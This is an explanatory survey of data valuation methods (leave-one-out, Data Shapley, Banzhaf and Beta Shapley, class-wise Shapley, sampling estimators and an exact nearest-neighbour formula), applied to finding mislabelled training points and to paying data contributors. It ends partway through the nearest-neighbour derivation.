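# Data valuation: finding mislabelled training data and paying the people who supply data

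## What it means to put a value on a training point

Data valuation gives each piece of training data a number for how much it helps or harms the resulting model. For example, several clinics might pool their patient records to train a model that predicts heart disease. Each record is a training point, made up of an input (the patient's medical history) and a label (whether a doctor diagnosed the disease). Some labels are wrong because a doctor missed the disease or a clerk ticked the wrong box, and nobody knows which ones they are. Checking a record against the original file takes time, so the people who run the project must decide which records to check first. If the model earns money, they must also decide how much to pay each clinic or patient.

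Both questions come from real projects. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, by Jia, Dao and colleagues, describes a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which each patient uploads an encrypted medical record to a shared store. A buyer trains a model on the records of a subset of patients and pays a sum that goes back to them. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, found several wrong labels even in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had presumed free of errors.

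### Measuring what a point adds

Valuing training data requires a way to score a model. The clinics hold back a validation set of records whose labels they trust, never train on them, and measure how well the model predicts them. This lets them define a utility function, which gives every subset of the training data a score. For classification, the usual choice is U(S) = acc(A(S)), where A(S) is the model produced by training the learning algorithm A on the subset S, and acc is its accuracy on the validation set (Wang and Jia, 2022, *Data Banzhaf*). *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) gives the empty subset the performance of the best constant guess.

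The marginal contribution of a point i to a subset S is the change in utility when i is added to S, U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S). The same definition works for a whole dataset from one contributor. Suppose a constant guess, used when there is no training data, gets 50% of the validation records right, a model trained on either clinic A's or clinic B's data alone gets 70%, and a model trained on both gets 72%. Clinic A's data then contributes 20 percentage points when added to the empty set, but only 2 when added to clinic B's data. Because the contribution depends on the subset, a valuation method must specify which subsets to consider and how to combine the results.

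Leave-one-out, the simplest method, measures how much a point adds to only one subset, the rest of the training set. The leave-one-out value of point i is U(N) − U(N \ {i}), where N is the full training set. In the example, each clinic gets 2 percentage points. A negative value means that the model predicts better without the point, so it might reveal a mislabelled point (one whose recorded label is wrong). The exact calculation requires one retraining for every point, which takes a lot of computation for a large dataset, but far fewer trainings than a method that uses every subset.

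The main weakness of leave-one-out valuation is that it undervalues redundant data. Suppose clinic B's records are an exact copy of clinic A's. The two together now give the same 70% accuracy as either alone, so removing either clinic changes nothing and both get a value of zero, although their data raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, show the same effect for single points. Their classifier labels a new input by a vote among the five training points closest to it. In a small two-dimensional dataset, only three training points had nonzero leave-one-out values, and none did after the researchers copied every point once.

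Cleaning suffers from this as much as payment does, since a wrong record entered twice can hide behind its own copy. (With models that fit all points at once, such as logistic regression, deleting one copy still shifts the model a little. Accuracy moves only if the shift is large enough to flip a prediction on some validation record.)

Leave-one-out can also give a value of zero to points that have no exact copy. *Scalability vs. Utility* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2019) derives the leave-one-out value for a nearest-neighbour model. The model's utility on one validation point is the share of the K closest training points that have the same label as the validation point. When one of those K points is removed, the next closest takes its place. The removed point's value is therefore 1/K if its label matches and its replacement's doesn't, −1/K if only the replacement's matches, and zero if both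 match or neither does. Every point outside the K closest also gets zero. With 1,000 training points and K = 5, at least 995 of them have a value of zero for that validation point, whatever their quality.

Even without this replacement effect, one more point rarely matters much to a large dataset. Kwon and Zou flipped the labels of a random 10% of the points in several 200-point datasets, then compared the average marginal contributions of clean and mislabelled points at every subset size. The averages differed clearly in small subsets, but their confidence bands overlapped in all the datasets once subsets exceeded about 150 points. Leave-one-out uses only the largest subset size, where the difference was hardest to see.

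### Wrong labels, noisy inputs and rare cases

How hard a bad point is to find depends on how it went wrong. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) sets out the standard models of label error. In the simplest, symmetric noise, each label flips with a fixed probability δ, and the new label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With ten classes and δ = 18%, each wrong class has a 2% chance. Experimenters like this model because it takes one line of code, but it doesn't closely match how people make mistakes.

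Real labelling errors tend to occur between similar classes. Northcutt and colleagues note that an annotator of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is more likely to mistake a leopard for a jaguar than for a bathtub. They estimated that 645 of its missile images are labelled "projectile", a broader class. Researchers call such errors class-conditional or asymmetric, and describe them with a table that gives a probability for each pair of true and recorded classes.

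Such a table gives every leopard the same chance of being mislabelled, but a blurred leopard in long grass is easier to get wrong than a sharp one. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the input. Islam and colleagues produce this noise deliberately by degrading images and letting a pool of classifiers relabel them. A photograph of a dog can lose so much contrast that the silhouette could pass for a black cat, and speckle can close the top of a handwritten 4 so that it looks like a 9. In their experiments, two well-known methods for learning from noisy labels failed in ways that did not appear at similar error rates on an existing synthetic benchmark, so the error rate alone is a poor measure of how hard the problem is.

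Relabelling cannot fix every mislabelled point. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) describes open-set noise, where the true class is not among the permitted labels. For example, a photograph of a fox might sit in a dataset that allows only "cat" and "dog". Someone who finds such a point has to remove it.

The kind of label error matters when judging a method for finding bad labels. A randomly flipped label usually disagrees with the labels of similar points. If annotators keep making the same mistake on the same kind of image, similar points may share the error, which makes the wrong label look correct. Yet *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) found that most studies on scoring difficult training points had tested their methods on uniform random flips.

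Feature noise is error in the input of a training point whose label is correct, such as a mistyped blood pressure. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, created it by adding white noise to a tenth of their training photographs of dogs and fish. An outlier is a point whose input comes from outside the population that the data should represent, such as Seedat and colleagues' example of a picture of a dog in a dataset of handwritten digits.

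Atypical points differ from outliers because they are rare but belong in the data, such as a photograph of an object from an odd angle or the record of a patient with an uncommon form of a disease. A curator may want to filter out an outlier, but should often keep an atypical point and perhaps collect more like it.

The data may not contain enough information to show whether a rare example is worth learning. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few common and most rare. Suppose a dataset of n points contains one example from some subpopulation. If that subpopulation makes up roughly 1/n of future cases, learning the example's label improves the model. If it is far rarer, learning the label gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to determine how common the subpopulation is.

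In Feldman's numerical illustration, with 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 possible items whose frequencies fall steeply, about 17% of the samples appear only once, and a learner that fails to fit them is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one. A wrong label is easier to spot where many similar points show the right one. In a sparse region there may be no similar points to compare it with, so a low data value there is a reason for a person to check the record but weak grounds for deleting it unchecked.

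Automatic deletion can also shrink a minority's share of the data. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class or group might disappear altogether from a filtered dataset. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) reports a milder version of this in German credit records. Removing more of the low-valued points tended to reduce the proportion of women in the data when the values came from two common estimates of the Shapley value. Leave-one-out values generally had a smaller effect.

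### A value holds for one model, one measure and one dataset

Ghorbani and Zou state that the value of a training point depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. A record that is very useful for training a logistic regression model may be of little use for training a neural network. Jia (2020), in *What is my data worth?*, illustrates the role of the task with Alice, a patient with disease A, whose record will be more useful for predicting that disease than for predicting others. Wang and Jia note that a point loses value when similar points join the training set, even though the point itself has not changed.

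Ghorbani and Zou found this dependence in data from UK Biobank, a large store of health records and measurements that 22 health centres gathered. They valued each centre's contribution to models that predict three cancers. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's value was noticeably negative. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease across the whole population, but healthy and diagnosed patients in the Nottingham data did not differ significantly in age. The researchers suspect that this mismatch explains the score, so the labels need not have been wrong. The same records might be valuable to someone building a model for patients like those in Nottingham.

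A training point's value also depends on the validation set. If the set holds mostly young patients, records of old patients will look useless. Errors in the validation set affect the values too. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the inputs of validation points without changing the training data, and the values of the training points shrank towards zero. They conclude that such values are not purely intrinsic to the training data.

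### An order for cleaning, an amount for payment

The clinics' two questions depend on different properties of the values. To find wrong labels, the clinics sort the records by value and check them from the lowest up until they run out of time or stop finding errors, so only the order matters. Kwon and Zou point out that multiplying every value by a positive constant leaves the order unchanged, so two methods whose values have quite different totals can work equally well for cleaning.

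Payment depends on the sizes of the values as well as their order. Suppose one method gives two clinics values of 3 and 1 and another gives them 2.1 and 2. The ranking is the same, but if the clinics split $100 in proportion to value, the first method pays them $75 and $25 and the second about $51 and $49. Adding the same constant to every value would also preserve the order but change the shares. A payment scheme therefore needs values with a meaningful zero and meaningful ratios, and an account of how they relate to the total to be paid out. It also needs a rule for contributors with negative values, such as Nottingham, who presumably won't agree to pay for having taken part.

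Data values are also hard to convert into money, because a utility function usually measures accuracy, which Wang and Jia observe often has no direct connection to money. One more percentage point of accuracy might be worth a lot to a hospital that needs it to meet a regulator's threshold, but nothing to a hospital that has already met it. Ghorbani and Zou open with the question of how to compensate people for their data, but they do not propose paying people exactly by value. They acknowledge that their framework leaves out privacy and a person's own connection to the data, and they recommend it more for the insight it gives than as a rule for payment.

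### From cooperative games to training data

The tools for valuing training data were developed before the problem arose. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) traces leave-one-out to a 1977 paper by the statistician R. D. Cook, who studied how a linear regression changes when one deletes an observation. The idea behind most later methods comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the players in a cooperative game should divide what they earn together, and derived a single rule from a short list of fairness conditions.

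In 2019 two groups applied that rule to machine learning, treating training points as the players and the model's performance as the earnings. Jia, Dao and colleagues posted *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* in February, and Ghorbani and Zou followed in April with the version they named Data Shapley. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits both with pioneering the approach. Leave-one-out removes a point only from the full dataset, whereas the Shapley value averages the point's marginal contributions over subsets of every size, including those that lack its duplicate. The two clinics with identical records, worth nothing under leave-one-out, would each receive 10 of the 20 percentage points.

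## The Shapley value and other averages of marginal contributions

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both average a point's marginal contributions to subsets of the other training points, and differ only in the weight they give to subsets of each size. Game theorists call such an average a semivalue if the weights depend only on subset size, are never negative and add up to 1. *Value theory without efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1981) characterised the whole family for games with finitely many players, and Kwon and Zou later applied it to training data.

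### The formula and its weights

Take a training set of n points. Let Δ(i, k) be the average marginal contribution of point i to all the subsets that contain exactly k of the other points, so that k runs from 0 (the empty set) to n − 1 (all the others). A semivalue is then

φ(i) = p(0)·Δ(i, 0) + p(1)·Δ(i, 1) + … + p(n − 1)·Δ(i, n − 1),

where p(k) is the weight on size k. The main methods choose these weights as follows.

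| Method | Weight p(k) on subsets of size k | With three training points: sizes 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 if k = n − 1, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Data Shapley | 1/n | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Data Banzhaf | (n−1 choose k) / 2^(n−1) | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Beta(α, β) Shapley | (n−1 choose k) · B(k + β, n − 1 − k + α) / B(α, β) | for α = 4, β = 1: 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 |

Here (n−1 choose k) is the number of subsets of size k of the other n − 1 points. B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y), where Γ(x) equals (x − 1)! for positive whole numbers x.

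Data Shapley, the Shapley value of a training point, gives every subset size the same total weight. Data Banzhaf gives every subset the same weight, whatever its size. It adapts an index that originally measured a player's influence in weighted voting (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025, *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*). Medium-sized subsets dominate the Banzhaf average because they are by far the most numerous. With 100 training points, about 95% of its weight falls on subsets of 40 to 59 points, which get 20% of the weight in the Shapley average.

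Beta Shapley has two parameters, α and β. Setting both to 1 gives Data Shapley. Raising α shifts weight towards small subsets, and raising β shifts it towards large ones until the result approaches leave-one-out. The average subset in the calculation contains a fraction β/(α + β) of the other points. In a 200-point dataset, this is about 100 points for Data Shapley, 40 for Beta(4, 1) and 12 for Beta(16, 1).

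(Papers often write the weight on each subset instead of the weight on each size. The Shapley weights then look unequal, |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! for a subset S with |S| points, but the values are the same.)

*A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives a second way to calculate the Shapley value alongside the subset formula. This method adds the training points one at a time in a random order and records how much the utility changes when point i is added. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all n! orders. Point i is equally likely to be in any position, which is why every subset size gets the same weight. Leave-one-out uses only the change in utility when point i is added last.

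### How small subsets expose a wrong label

Suppose a training set has two clean points, A and B, and one mislabelled point, C. A constant guess gets half of the validation records right, so U(∅) = 0.5. A model trained on A alone or B alone scores 0.7, and one trained on C alone scores 0.3. A model trained on A and B scores 0.8, and one trained on C and either clean point scores 0.5. A model trained on all three scores 0.8.

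C's marginal contribution is −0.2 to the empty set (0.5 falls to 0.3), −0.2 to A, −0.2 to B and 0 to AB, so its averages for subsets of size 0, 1 and 2 are −0.2, −0.2 and 0. A contributes 0.2 to the empty set, 0.1 to B, 0.2 to C and 0.3 to BC, so its averages are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.3. B's averages are the same as A's. The Shapley value is the mean of the three averages, which is (−0.2 − 0.2 + 0)/3 ≈ −0.133 for C and (0.2 + 0.15 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.217 for A. The Banzhaf value is the mean of the four marginal contributions, which is −0.6/4 = −0.15 for C and 0.8/4 = 0.2 for A.

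| Method | A and B, each | C | Sum of the three values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.300 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Data Shapley | 0.217 | −0.133 | 0.300 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.200 | −0.150 | 0.250 |
| Beta(4, 1) Shapley | 0.193 | −0.187 | 0.200 |

Leave-one-out misses the wrong label because it compares only AB with ABC, and adding C makes no difference once A and B are both present. C still ranks last, but a harmless redundant record would also get a value of zero. In a large dataset, where leave-one-out may give zero to nearly every point, C would not stand out. The other methods also measure the effect of adding C to one clean point or none, which lowers performance by 20 percentage points in every case. Methods that put more weight on those small subsets give C a lower value.

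All four sets of values come from the same eight utilities. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that when a language model is tuned on preference data from several sources, changing from one semivalue to another likewise requires only new weights, with no extra training runs. For more than a handful of points, training on every subset takes too much compute, so in practice all these methods except leave-one-out rely on sampling.

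Kwon and Zou designed Beta Shapley to put more weight on small subsets. They support this with the experiment in which clean and mislabelled points became hard to tell apart in large subsets, and with a statistical argument. As the subset grows, one more point changes the model less, so the average marginal contribution shrinks. The variance of that average across random draws of the other points grows roughly with the square of the subset size, which they prove for sizes that grow more slowly than the square root of n. Large subsets therefore add much more noise than signal, but Data Shapley weights them as heavily as small ones.

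Their detection tests partly support this. They flipped 10% of the labels in 15 datasets, trained logistic regression models, and measured how well each method found the flipped points. They used the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged points that are flipped) and recall (the share of flipped points that are flagged). Beta(16, 1) averaged 0.458, Data Shapley 0.411 and leave-one-out 0.178. A method that used only subsets containing one other point scored 0.442, slightly worse than Beta(16, 1), because a model often fails to train on so little data.

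The best weights also depend on the model. Wang and Jia ran a similar test with neural networks, whose training is partly random. On the nine datasets where they could calculate every method, Data Shapley, Data Banzhaf and Beta(4, 1) each came first three times, and Beta(16, 1) never did.

### The four axioms

The Shapley value's claim to fairness comes from four conditions, or axioms.

Symmetry requires two points to get the same value if they make the same contribution to every subset that contains neither of them, as A and B do. A record's value therefore cannot depend on who supplied it or where it is in the file. However, two points with equal values need not make the same contributions. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) points out that they may be useful for different things, so someone who has already chosen some data may have good reason to prefer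 one of them.

The null player axiom gives a value of zero to any point that never changes the utility of any subset it joins. A duplicate is not a null player, because it can still add utility when the original is absent. The copied clinic records in the earlier example add nothing to the originals, but they add 20 percentage points to the empty set. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) calls symmetry and the null player condition the two "fairness axioms" that researchers regard as fundamental to any sound valuation method.

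Under a stronger version, the dummy axiom, a point that adds the same amount c to every subset has the value c. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that this assumes contributions are additive, whereas training points usually interact. Even in the three-point example, A adds between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the subset.

Linearity requires that if a utility function U is a weighted sum of two others, a point's value under U is the same weighted sum of its values under those two. Validation accuracy is an average over validation records, so an analyst can value a training point for each validation record separately and then average the results. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) explains this in terms of sums. The separate values also show which patients a training record helps the model to diagnose.

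Efficiency requires the values to add up to the total gain, U(N) − U(∅), where N is the full training set. The term does not refer to computing time here. Many papers write the total as U(N), which assumes that the empty set has a utility of zero. In the example, this would mean dividing up 0.8 instead of 0.3, even though a constant guess achieves 0.5 without any data.

The Shapley value is efficient because every order takes the utility from 0.5 to 0.8. The changes in each order therefore add up to 0.3, and so do the average changes for A, B and C. For example, the changes are 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the order A, B, C, and −0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 in the order C, A, B.

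Lloyd Shapley proved that only one rule, the Shapley value, satisfies all four axioms. Every semivalue satisfies the three axioms other than efficiency, and *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) notes that the Shapley value is the only semivalue that also satisfies efficiency.

The original Data Shapley paper wrongly states that symmetry, the null player condition and additivity (a simple form of linearity) determine the Shapley formula up to a constant, and that leave-one-out fails them. Leave-one-out satisfies all three. Removing a null player from the full dataset changes nothing, removing either of two points with equal contributions causes the same drop, and the drop for a sum of utility functions is the sum of the drops for each. But leave-one-out violates efficiency, since its values in the example sum to 0.6, twice the actual gain. The case for Data Shapley over other semivalues as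 a fair division therefore rests on efficiency, an axiom that many researchers in the field consider dispensable.

### Why some methods give up efficiency

Leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf and Beta Shapley (unless both parameters are 1) give up efficiency, the requirement that values add up to the total. This matters little for cleaning, which uses only the order of the values. Wang and Jia add that values need not add up to a total that is only an accuracy score. Efficiency requires equal weight on every subset size, so a method must give it up to favour the small subsets that reveal wrong labels, or to use the weights that Wang and Jia recommend for models whose training involves randomness.

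These arguments are weaker when the values determine payments. In a report version of the 1981 paper, Neyman, Dubey and Weber call efficiency a natural requirement when the purpose is to describe fair division. Someone could restore the right total by rescaling. Multiplying the Banzhaf values in the example by 1.2 gives A and B 0.24 each and C −0.18, which add up to 0.3. But the multiplier depends on the utility function, so the rescaled values no longer satisfy linearity. (They can't satisfy all four axioms, since only the Shapley value does.)

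Without the efficiency axiom, the total value still depends on the weights. Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues with the same sum for every utility function are identical. Choosing weights for their ability to detect errors therefore also determines the total value to be shared out.

*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) keeps efficiency but gives up symmetry. It addresses data derived from other data, such as the slightly altered copies of photographs often used to enlarge a training set. If a firm trains a model on creators' data plus an exact copy and sells the model, symmetry gives the firm half of the value even though the copy adds no information.

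Their method sorts the points into ranked groups and averages only over orders in which the originals arrive before anything derived from them. An original gets the value it would have if the derived data did not exist, and derived data gets credit only for what it adds to the full set of originals. If one of the two clinics with identical records copied the other, the asymmetric version gives the original all 20 percentage points and the copy nothing, instead of 10 each. Somebody has to establish who copied whom, because the formula cannot determine it.

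### Separating a point's own class from the others

Class-wise Shapley changes the utility function because overall accuracy can hide how a point affects different classes. Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022) show this in *CS-SHAPLEY* with two images from the same class of a photograph dataset. Adding either image to the training set changed overall accuracy by the same amount, but one raised accuracy on its own class and the other lowered it. They argue that the second image deserves a lower value, since a point that harms its own class may be mislabelled or noisy.

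The class-wise utility function treats a point's effect on accuracy in its own class differently from its effect on accuracy in other classes. Let a be the number of correct predictions on validation records from the point's own class, divided by the size of the whole validation set, and let b be the same figure for all other classes. Overall accuracy is a + b, while the class-wise utility is a·e^b, so accuracy on the point's own class counts directly and accuracy on the others acts as a multiplier.

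Suppose a model gets 30 of 50 validation records right in each of two classes, so that a = b = 0.30 and the utility is about 0.405. Adding one point of the first class gives four more correct predictions in that class and changes nothing else, so the utility rises to 0.34·e^0.30 ≈ 0.459. A different point of the same class, added instead, loses two correct predictions in that class and gains six in the other. Both points raise overall accuracy by four percentage points, but the second lowers the utility slightly, to 0.28·e^0.36 ≈ 0.401.

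To value the points in one class, the method draws a random subset of the training data from the other classes, holds it fixed and calculates Shapley values among the points in the class. It repeats this for many such subsets (500 in the researchers' implementation) and averages the results. Every subset of the other classes counts equally, so the calculation is a Shapley average within the class and a Banzhaf-style average across the rest. The method then rescales the values in each class so that they add up to the accuracy on that class.

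Schoch and colleagues prove that, up to two constants, a·e^b is the only function of its general type that satisfies two conditions they consider desirable. One gives priority to accuracy on the point's own class. The other requires the multipliers for separate parts of the other classes' validation data to combine by multiplication. This comes close to assuming an exponential, so the theorem gives the formula less independent support than it appears to. Their experiments provide better support, since class-wise Shapley beat three existing methods in almost all tests on nine datasets with four kinds of classifier.

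However, a mislabelled point does not always reduce accuracy on the class it is labelled with. If a classifier copies the label of the nearest training point, adding a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" can only change predictions to "cat". This may reduce accuracy on dogs, but it can never reduce accuracy on cats. The damage then affects the class-wise utility only through b, where a small change has a times the effect of the same change in a. In the numerical example above, that is less than a third of the effect.

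### What the axioms leave open

Data Shapley and class-wise Shapley both use Shapley's averaging, but they can rank the same records differently. Shapley's axioms do not determine which method is fairer, because they take the utility function as given. They specify how to divide a gain once everyone agrees on what every subset of the data would have achieved, which is hard to agree on for training data.

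Diehl and Wilson point to decisions that do not affect the final model. One is how to score subsets too small to train on. Suppose an analyst decides that a single point is not enough and gives A, B and C alone a utility of 0.5 each, the same as a constant guess. The other utilities stay the same. Adding C now never changes the utility, which stays at 0.5 when C joins the empty set, A or B, and at 0.8 when it joins AB. C is therefore a null player, and its Shapley value rises from −0.133 to zero, while A and B drop from 0.217 to 0.15 each. Both divisions satisfy all four axioms and add up to 0.3, and the model trained on the full dataset is the same in both cases.

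Analysts may make this decision without noticing. Diehl and Wilson found that OpenDataVal, an open-source package for data valuation, by default ignores subsets of fewer than five points, whatever the dataset or model. In other cases the analyst must invent a rule. With 1,000 records and 100 input variables, for example, ordinary linear regression has no unique solution for subsets of fewer than 100 records. The analyst could switch to a regression method that works on small samples, or treat these subsets as worthless.

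Such subsets carry 10% of the weight in Data Shapley, about 34% in Beta(4, 1) and 81% in Beta(16, 1), but almost none in Data Banzhaf. So the weights that make wrong labels easier to spot also make the values depend more on an arbitrary rule.

The effect can be large in real data. Diehl and Wilson varied the cut-off for small subsets from zero to a tenth of the dataset. In a credit dataset, this could change the median record's Shapley value by about five times the average value.

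The performance measure is also open to choice. Tamine and colleagues point out that accuracy and the F1-score are both defensible for a classifier that tells dogs from cats. On a credit dataset, the two measures produced Shapley rankings with a correlation of −0.47, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. A record near the top under one measure would often be near the bottom under the other.

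A defender of the Shapley value could rightly say that these disagreements are about the utility function and that no division rule can resolve them. But this limits what the axioms can justify. When firms cooperate, there may be some record of what smaller groups of them earned, but nobody deploys a model trained on A and C alone, so its utility is always hypothetical. Diehl and Wilson see promise in utility functions that estimate the money a model would earn or lose through the decisions it informs, though these estimates also rest on uncertain assumptions. They conclude that the axioms gain practical legitimacy only when the people affected agree on how to define and score the hypothetical models.

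Without such agreement, whoever calculates the values can look for a utility function that favours a preferred group. Linearity makes this search quick. If the utility is the true-positive rate minus a penalty times the false-positive rate, an analyst can value every point once for each rate, then combine the two values for any penalty without recalculating them.

Leave-one-out depends less on some of these choices. It never uses small subsets, and its ranking stays the same if someone replaces the performance score with any increasing function of it, such as its square when scores are positive. But it gave the mislabelled point C a value of zero.

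## Estimating the averages without training every subset

A training set of n points has 2^n subsets. If each model takes one second to train, training on every subset of 30 points takes 34 years, and no computer could do it for 1,000 points. Researchers avoid this by sampling subsets, by switching to a model for which a formula gives each point's value, or by tracking each point's effect during a single training run.

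### Sampling random orders

Ghorbani and Zou's method, truncated Monte Carlo, relies on the Shapley value being an average over random orders.

1. Record the utility of the full training set, U(N), and of the empty set, U(∅).
2. Shuffle the training points.
3. Add the points one at a time in the shuffled order. Retrain after each addition and credit the new point with the change in utility.
4. Once the utility is within a chosen tolerance of U(N), stop training and credit every remaining point in that order with zero.
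5. Shuffle again and repeat until the averages settle. A point's estimated value is the mean of its credits.

In the earlier example, points A and B are clean and point C is mislabelled. In the order A, B, C, the utility reaches its final level of 0.8 after A and B are added, so C gets zero credit without training the model again. Averaging the credits from this order and the order C, A, B gives 0.2 each for A and B and −0.1 for C, close to the exact values of 0.217 and −0.133.

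Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance by resampling the validation set to see how much a model's score varies by chance. Smaller differences are hard to tell from noise. Adding one more point to a large subset usually changes the model little.

Truncation ignores any effect that points late in an order would have had on the model. In each order, the total credit differs from the true gain by less than the tolerance, but the error may be spread unevenly across points. A point that helps only after the model has learned the common cases could lose most of its credit. A small subset can also come within the tolerance by chance, and then every later point in that order gets zero. When Ghorbani and Zou kept only the first quarter of each order, the values had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those from complete orders. Their estimates had correlations above 0.98 with exact Shapley values, but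 they made that comparison only on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points.

Sampling still takes a lot of computation. In their nearest-neighbour paper, Jia and colleagues give a standard bound on the number of shuffles needed to bring every estimate within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ. The bound is (r²/2ε²)·ln(2n/δ), where n is the number of training points and r is the width of the range of possible changes in utility. When utility is accuracy, changes range from −1 to 1, so r = 2. With 1,000 points, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 212,000 shuffles, or 212 million trainings without truncation.

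Even that precision may not be enough. If 1,000 points together raise accuracy by 0.3, their average value is 0.0003, about a thirtieth of the permitted error. The bound is loose because most changes are far smaller than the range allows. In practice, Jia and colleagues report in *Scalability vs. Utility* that sampling could handle about 1,000 points in a reasonable time for logistic regression and shallow neural networks, but not larger datasets or deep networks. Valuing groups of points takes less computation. Ghorbani and Zou sorted 60,000 hospital records into 146 demographic groups and valued each group as a unit.

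### Using every trained model for every point

The Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, can be estimated by training fewer models. Wang and Jia draw one collection of subsets, flipping a fair coin to decide whether each point goes into a subset, and train one model per subset. They estimate the value of point i as the mean utility of the subsets that contain i minus the mean utility of those that don't. This uses the same models for every point, whereas the obvious method draws new random subsets for each point and trains a model with and without that point each time.

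Of the eight subsets of A, B and C, the four that contain C have a mean utility of 0.525, and the other four 0.675. The difference, −0.15, is C's exact Banzhaf value. Grouping the same eight subsets by whether they contain A gives A's value, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Every point's estimate therefore uses every trained model, which reduces the bound on the number of trainings by a factor of n.

This works because the coin flips are independent, so the rest of a subset is a uniformly random selection of the other points whether or not the subset contains i. Wang and Jia prove that no way of drawing subsets makes this simple difference of means equal the Shapley value, or any semivalue other than Banzhaf. Reweighting the subsets can correct the Shapley estimate, but for large n the weights are so uneven that the calculation is numerically unstable.

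### Equal data, unequal estimates

Shapley values estimated by sampling can violate the fairness axioms that justify using the Shapley value. In *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that identical training points received different estimated values, which violates the symmetry axiom.

The two clinics with identical records show how this happens. Whichever clinic comes first in an order gets all 20 percentage points, and the other gets nothing. If an organiser samples ten orders and clinic A comes first in seven, the estimates are 14 points for clinic A and 6 for the other, although the exact value for each is 10. Ten random orders split five to five only about a quarter of the time, so the result is usually unfair. Even after 1,000 orders, the two estimates typically differ by about half a percentage point.

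Estimates from complete random orders still satisfy two of the axioms. The credits in each order add up to the total gain, and a point that never changes the utility gets exactly zero. The Banzhaf estimate can give such a point a small positive or negative value by chance, because it compares two groups of subsets that also differ in their other members.

Zhou and colleagues replace the exact axioms with approximate ones. A point with a true value of zero must have an estimate close to zero, points with equal values must have similar estimates, and the estimate for a more valuable point must not fall below that for a less valuable one by more than a set margin. The margin combines a relative error ε₁ and an absolute error ε₂. The estimates are "probably approximately" fair if all these conditions hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

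The fairness guarantee depends on a fidelity score for each point, (|φ| + ε₂/ε₁)² divided by the variance of the estimate, where φ is the true value. When the same orders are used to estimate several points' values, even the lowest score must be at least n/(ε₁²δ). For 100 points (n = 100), a relative error of 10% (ε₁ = 0.1) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that minimum is 200,000. If a point's value is large compared with ε₂/ε₁, the standard deviation of its estimate must then be less than about 1/450 of the value. This bound is cautious, but it suggests how much sampling a contract would need if it promised contributors fair treatment.

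Their algorithm uses each new sample on the point with the lowest score, since some points have much more variable marginal contributions than others. It also learns which subset sizes to sample more often. In their tests, it met the fairness conditions better than existing estimators with similar accuracy. For exact copies, a simpler remedy is to give each copy the average of their estimates. That doesn't help with different records that happen to have the same value, because nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

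### An exact formula for nearest neighbours

Sampling error disappears if the model is simple enough for exact calculation. Jia and colleagues derived exact Shapley values for K-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which need no training.

Suppose we number the training points by distance from one validation record, from 1 (nearest) to n (farthest). Let m(i) be 1 if point i has the same label as the record and 0 otherwise. The utility of a subset is the number of matching labels among its K points nearest the record, divided by K.

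Start with the farthest point. It can only affect the utility of a subset with fewer than K points, where there is still a free place among the neighbours. It then adds m(n)/K. This happens for K of the n subset sizes, each with a weight of 1/n, so

φ(n) = m(n)/n.

The Shapley values of points i and i + 1 differ by the average difference in utility between adding i and adding i + 1 to a subset S that contains neither. If S has at least K points nearer than i, adding either point leaves the utility unchanged. Otherwise, either point would join the K nearest and displace the same neighbour, if any, so the utilities differ by (m(i) − m(i + 1))/K.

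It remains to find how often S has fewer than K of the i − 1 nearer points. Imagine a random order in which i and i + 1 share one place and S is everything before them. Relative to the nearer points, the shared place is equally likely to be first, second, and so on up to i-th. The chance that fewer than K nearer points precede it is therefore min(K, i)/i, which gives

φ(i) = φ(i + 1) + [(m(i) − m(i + 1))/K] · min(K, i)/i.

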